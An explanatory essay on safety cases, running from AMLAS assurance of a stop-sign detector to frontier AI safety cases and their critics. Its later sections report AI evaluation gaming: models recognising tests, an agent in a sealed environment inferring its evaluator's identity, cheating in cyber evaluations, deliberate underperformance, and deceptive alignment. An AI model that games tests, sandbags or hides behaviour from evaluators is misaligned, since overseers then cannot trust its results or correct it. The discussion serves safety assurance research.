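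Whiteside is not an author of the 2021 paper or the 2022 overview, nor one of the nine inventors on the patent application about error models. IPQwery's *Five AI Limited*, a listing of the company's patents, names Whiteside on at least three filings about a related problem, how to test a planner in many driving scenarios. One covers a display that plots how the car scores on driving rules over time, and another covers a method for generating varied road layouts. In the filing closest to the earlier work on aviation, Whiteside and Marco Ferri give each scenario a risk score based on how likely it is and how severe the resulting failure or near-failure would be. The NASA Ames barrier models also combined probability with severity, although the filing's abstract doesn't mention those models.

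### A safety argument for a stop-sign detector

Whiteside does not appear to have published a safety case for a perception system. The University of York's method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), shows what one would contain, and the study for the Department for Transport drew on it. Paterson and colleagues divide the work into six stages, each with a reusable GSN pattern, and illustrate them with a camera-based detector for stop signs.

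| Stage | What the developer argues | Stop-sign example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Scope | The detector's safety requirements follow from the hazards to the vehicle | Detect a sign on the car's path in 95% of frames within 80 metres; report a non-existent sign in under 1% of frames; locate signs to within 1.2 metres |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable targets for the network capture those requirements | A mean average precision of at least 0.90, over stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage to the sign |
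| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Remove German signs that British roads don't have; add synthetic images of heavy rain |
| 4. Learning | The choice of model and training method is suitable | Start from an established detector; weigh missed signs against false ones |
| 5. Verification | The network meets its targets on images that its developers have not used | Independent and deliberately difficult images; proofs about fog |
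| 6. Deployment | The network still meets the requirements in the vehicle | Test again on the car's own computer; monitor the conditions on the road |

Mean average precision combines how many signs the network finds, how many of its reports are correct and how well it locates them. The step from safety requirements to this score needs careful justification, because a good average could hide one kind of stop sign that the network misses in every frame. The 1% limit on false reports is also looser than it looks, because at 20 frames per second it would allow a false stop sign every five seconds on average. The car is therefore safe only if the rest of its software ignores isolated reports.

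Robustness results would be used in the argument at the verification stage. A certificate from PaRoT could support the claim that a formally stated property holds for the network. PaRoT does not provide the justification AMLAS also requires that the property expresses the intent of the safety requirement, or the claim that the mathematical model adequately represents the network and its surroundings. Paterson and colleagues get closer to road conditions with DeepCert, a tool that represents fog by a single number and finds the level at which the detector falls below its target. In their illustrative graph, this level is 0.5, which a developer would compare with the fog expected in normal operation. The proof still covers only foggy versions of the images in the verification set.

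Simulation could help earlier, at the requirements stage, where AMLAS lets developers check the network's targets by simulating a vehicle that meets them. A perception error model seems well suited to this. Engineers could vary how often the detector misses a sign and whether it misses several times in a row, then see when the car fails to stop. Simulation results also belong in the safety case for the whole vehicle, because AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component. Hawasly and colleagues stress the need for this system-level evidence, citing the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's argument that reliable components are not enough to make a system safe. The developer would have to show that the error model's mistakes match those of the real perception system on real roads, and the comparison in Carla is only a first step towards that.

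### From test images to the road

Even with both kinds of evidence, a developer who wanted to claim that the car detects stop signs throughout its operational design domain would first need a complete description of that domain. The conditions listed for the stop-sign detector already give 1,728 combinations, and AMLAS's example data requirements include images of every combination that can occur. Yet the list includes neither snow nor a dirty camera. Paterson and colleagues say that how to assure the completeness of such descriptions is still being researched.

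The images also have to resemble what the car will meet. Certificates cover inputs close to the test images, and an error model is trained on the mistakes a detector made in a particular set of scenes. If neither set includes a faded sign behind a hedge, neither method is likely to reveal that the detector misses it. Neither method measures how often difficult conditions occur. The 85% figure for PaRoT is the share of digits it certified in a test set. To turn a similar figure for stop signs into a probability of failure per mile, a developer would need to know how often each kind of scene occurs on the route.

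Independent teams have applied AMLAS to real problems, including automatic braking for pedestrians. Paterson and colleagues take this as evidence that developers can use the method, and they are still evaluating how effective it is. AMLAS relies on monitoring in service to cover the gaps that remain after testing, with a fallback such as switching to another component when the network no longer meets its requirements. Developers design the monitors from the same description of the operating environment as the tests, so the monitors may also miss a condition that the tests left out.

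## How far safety-case methods carry over to other AI systems

The application of these methods to general-purpose AI, such as the large language models behind chatbots, comes from other authors and from reasoning about the methods themselves, not from Whiteside.

### How safety cases reached frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. In August 2024 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, announced a programme of safety case "sketches" for models more advanced than any that existed. A sketch is a best guess at the argument and evidence a full safety case would need. Two developers had already included the idea of a safety case in their policies. Anthropic planned "affirmative cases" for a future level of capability, and Google DeepMind's deployment measures included a safety case checked by a red team,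 a group that tries to break a system's protections.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that a developer write the safety case, an independent party review it, and a board or regulator then decide whether to release the model. Its example uses an "inability argument", which is the claim that the model lacks the capabilities to cause a catastrophe.

| Part | Example |
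| --- | --- |
| Scope | A model open to anyone with a free online account. The developer must write a new safety case once further training or better prompts and tools improve the model beyond a stated margin |
| Objective | Less than a 1-in-10-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people |
| Argument | The model does not cross any of several limits on dangerous capabilities |
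| Evidence | Capability tests, outside red-teaming, expert advice on where to set the limits, forecasts of later improvements |

Buhl and colleagues offered this as an illustration, without claiming it was sound. The evidence falls far short of showing that the objective is met. A developer would need about 30 million years of operation without such an event to confirm the figure with 95% confidence, by the rule of thumb for road miles. The case therefore depends almost entirely on the argument that a model below the limits can't give anyone serious help.

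In February 2025 Buhl, Hilton and colleagues wrote for AISI, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, that they could not yet write full and correct safety cases for frontier systems. They did not know how to word the top claim, which notation to use, how to quantify confidence or how far to rely on capability tests. An example safety case for safeguards against misuse followed in May. From then until mid-November 2026, no title or summary on AISI's blog mentioned safety cases. Most of the posts are about tests of models and their safeguards. The work may continue under other names, since AISI describes safety cases in *Our Research Agenda* (2025) as a way to decide which experiments to run first.

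Twelve companies had published safety policies for frontier AI by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A policy covers all of a company's models, whereas a safety case covers one system. The safety case also has to justify the policy, for example by explaining why a model below the policy's thresholds is safe enough. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) described the safety cases published by developers, most notably Anthropic, as initial or preliminary.

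### The model and its setting

Habli and colleagues work at the University of York, where AMLAS was also developed. They criticise the frontier AI work for examining what a model can do without considering where people will use it. Their BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") approach links four arguments in GSN. The top argument is ethical and covers who benefits from the system and who bears the risk. The next level covers the hazards of each system in its setting, and the lowest covers the models inside the system. Arguments about models trained for one purpose follow AMLAS, and those about general-purpose models follow a separate pattern.

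One of their examples is a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, including doses of drugs that raise blood pressure. A sudden change in dose can seriously harm a patient. The system recommended a large change in 35% of cases, while clinicians made one in 3% of the same cases. The York researchers penalised large changes during training and adjusted the system's inputs, which cut the figure to 8%. That is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, and a comparison on past cases can't show how patients would fare. The researchers could make this correction only because they knew what the system was for and how it could hurt someone.

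The general-purpose pattern is less developed. It is largely a GSN version of an earlier proposal by Clymer and colleagues, in which the argument is either that a model can't cause a catastrophe or that controls reduce the risk. Habli and colleagues accept that some capabilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests, are worrying in any setting. They want developers to show with high confidence that a model lacks these capabilities, and then to assess safety as soon as the setting is known.

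Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that engineers can predict the hazards of a system with a specific function from that function and its surroundings. For example, an AI medical adviser doesn't need to give instructions for making chemical weapons, so its builders can block them. But the hazards of a general-purpose model depend on everything people might do with it. Such a model also faces more demands than any single application, so perhaps it should meet a higher standard, though any standard is harder for it to meet.

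Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to place little trust in the AI and to surround it with simpler, conventionally engineered guards. This can work for a car, where radar can trigger the brakes, but it works badly for a model that rewrites text, because a guard can't distinguish improving the user's English from disguising plagiarism. They also think that red-teaming falls far short of what the alleged risk of mass-casualty weapons would require. For the most critical aircraft electronics, they note, assurance typically costs more than development.

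They describe language models as having no real model of the world and expect frequent failures as a result. Recent progress has made that view hard to defend, but their argument about hazards doesn't depend on it. If anything, better models make the problem worse, because people find more uses for them.

### Criticism from safety engineering

Habli also co-authored a sharper critique, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). It starts from the usual reason for applying safety cases to frontier AI, their record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. That record supports the new safety cases only if they keep the methods behind it. In those industries, engineers begin the safety case alongside the design. They list hazards, reduce each risk, record the remaining risk and update the safety case until the system is retired. According to Feakins and colleagues,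 people writing safety cases for frontier AI mostly take a finished model and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing dangerous. Engineers also test aircraft engines, including for bird strikes, but the case for an engine's safety depends on decisions they made throughout its development.

The top goal in their case study is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. One branch deals with deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. The other deals with a model helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each branch covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

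The paper also sketches how a developer might reduce the weapons risk in steps. Dangerous knowledge enters through the training data, which is too large for a developer to remove all such knowledge. Training on human feedback makes harmful answers less likely, and training the model to reason about safety rules reduces the risk further. A named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risks, including that human feedback can make the model more likely to flatter users.

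This is still an outline. Two hazardous events can't support a claim about catastrophe in general, and Feakins and colleagues say there may be many more. Their evidence is published research rather than results for a particular model, and they give no figure for the remaining risk.

The charge of neglect is partly fair, because the published examples concentrate on deployment. But Buhl and colleagues mentioned in 2024 that some industries start a safety case before they build the system, and the 2025 post for AISI includes a scenario in which engineers consult an evolving safety case before they retrain a model. AISI also borrows two hazard-analysis methods, fault trees and System-Theoretic Process Analysis, from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge some of this but find the treatment too brief.

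They also make a smaller, weaker complaint, that a frontier safety case rests a claim directly on evidence with no argument in between. That safety case uses a different notation, Claims Arguments Evidence, which has a separate element for the argument. In GSN, goals can rest directly on evidence, and they do so in the critics' own case study.

### Folding

Feakins and colleagues cite Denney and Whiteside's 2012 paper as an example of GSN at NASA, but they don't use folding. Folding should work on their argument, because the hicase theorems concern only how the boxes connect. A reader could then fold the branch on weapons and study the one on deceptive alignment. The writer might first have to rearrange the diagram, because the hicase rules are stricter than the GSN standard.

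One difficulty in applying hicases to general-purpose models is that a hicase has to be a tree, in which no node has two parents, but arguments about these models tend to share claims. For example, the claim that testers brought out the model's full abilities supports every conclusion that the model can't do something dangerous, whether the danger is a virus or a cyberattack. In a tree, the writer has to repeat this claim in every branch that uses it. If it turns out to be false, someone must find and correct each copy. Closed folds may hide both the copies and how much of the safety case depends on the claim. The NASA team solved a similar problem for bow-ties by keeping events and barriers in a shared list. A safety case for a general-purpose model would need something like this for claims.

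### Barrier models

A barrier model requires a list of hazards and, for its calculations, a failure probability for each barrier. Engineers can draw up a useful list for the sepsis system, but Feakins and colleagues say it is still unclear which hazardous events belong on the list for a general-purpose model. They ask, for instance, whether a badly specified goal counts as a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage.

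The probabilities are even harder to confirm. Bloomfield and Rushby consider two systems that each fail on at most 1 in 10,000 demands. If their failures are independent, unlike those of the observer and the radar, both systems fail together on at most 1 in 100 million demands. Testers would need about 300 million trials without a joint failure to confirm that figure. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that testers have no feasible way to validate independence, though they can gain modest confidence in it and detect signs that it is absent.

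Linked failures are a particular concern with language models. If a company uses one model to write medical notes and another to check them, and both come from the same base model, they may make the same mistake about a drug. Misuse is another problem, because people who want a harmful answer can keep trying until a request gets through. A safeguard therefore has no fixed failure rate of the kind engineers might measure for a radar.

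The diagrams are still useful without probabilities. AdvoCATE can warn about missing barriers and repeated controls without them, and a developer could use similar checks to find a hazard that only one safeguard covers. AISI's researchers already use a comparable structure. They break a dangerous capability, such as an AI copying itself across the internet, into smaller abilities, arrange these in a directed graph without loops, and build tests for each. The nodes are abilities instead of barriers, and nothing in the agenda suggests a link to the NASA work.

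The calculations are most credible when the last barrier is a simple, well-understood system. Bloomfield and Rushby take a nuclear plant as their model, where a control system and a limiting system keep the reactor within safe bounds and a separate shutdown system provides the safety guarantee. The first two systems mainly reduce how often the shutdown system has to act. An AI system with a narrow job may allow a similar arrangement, but a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious equivalent of shutting down the reactor.

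### Robustness certificates

PaRoT's certificates rely on a limit to how much each pixel may change. Text has no comparable measure of change. Changing "10 mg" to "100 mg" in a question about a drug adds only one character but should change the answer, while rewording the whole question should leave the advice the same. A certificate based on the number of changed characters would require the same answer for both doses and would not cover the reworded question.

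Even for images, Habli and colleagues find that robustness to small input changes "lacks semantic meaning". With language, outputs are also harder to compare. Unlike an image of a digit, which has one correct label, a request to plan a research project has many good answers, so a developer would first have to define which differences between answers matter.

Certificates might still suit narrow tasks. If a model's only job is to copy a dose from a prescription into a form, developers could list the permitted ways of writing the dose and try to prove that the model handles them all. The proof would have to cover a far larger network than PaRoT's. Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to struggle with general-purpose networks, and Bloomfield and Rushby add that proofs about neural networks are often more like checks for particular faults than proofs that the whole system is correct.

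It is often easier to check what a model produces than to check the model itself. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that if a plan, a design or a piece of software passes a trustworthy checking tool, it doesn't matter how the AI came up with it. This approach is closer to Whiteside's early work than to PaRoT, because a proof assistant accepts a valid proof whoever or whatever wrote it. It requires a precise statement of what the output should achieve, which most requests to a chatbot lack.

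### A model with no fixed route

The StreetWise cars drove one loop in south London, and their safety case applied only to that route. Buhl and colleagues accept that the scope of a frontier safety case will often be open-ended use by large numbers of people. Such a scope excludes very little, and tests can cover only a tiny part of it.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest dividing a car's operational design domain into "micro-ODDs", such as heavy traffic or open motorway, each with a guard suited to it. A company that builds a product on a language model could do something similar by limiting the product to a few tasks, but the model's developer can't do this for every customer. The study for the Department for Transport, to which Whiteside contributed, proposed separate reports from a vehicle's manufacturer and its operator. By analogy, the model's developer could report on its general capabilities,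 and each company that deploys it on the hazards of its own use. This would suit a hospital or a bank, but it would do little to prevent the model's use for weapons, because that danger begins when the developer makes the model available to the public.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Safety cases for cars assume that behaviour in tests is evidence of behaviour on the road. Language models give a new reason to doubt this kind of assumption, because they may detect that they are being tested and behave differently. In April 2026 AISI described an agent that, from inside a sealed test environment, worked out the organisation's name, inferred a human operator's identity and reconstructed a timeline of some of the organisation's research.

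If a model recognises that it is being tested, the results are weaker evidence about real use, though recognition alone doesn't prove that the model behaves differently in tests. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, 1,000 trials without a failure suggest a failure rate below 0.3%. This holds for real use only if the trials resemble real use in every way that affects the model's behaviour. If the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the 0.3% applies only to tests.

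AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities. Cheating that raises a score makes a model look more capable than it is, which is a fairly safe error in an inability argument. But a model that deliberately does badly would look less capable than it is, and the argument could then lead to the approval of a dangerous system. AISI's research agenda includes work on detecting deliberate underperformance.

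A developer who relies on test results therefore needs separate evidence that the model behaves the same way outside tests. Records of ordinary use could provide some of this evidence, much as Five compared its stand-in with a real detector in simulation. These records would help most with common failures, because even very large records may not include any of the catastrophes that frontier safety cases are meant to rule out.
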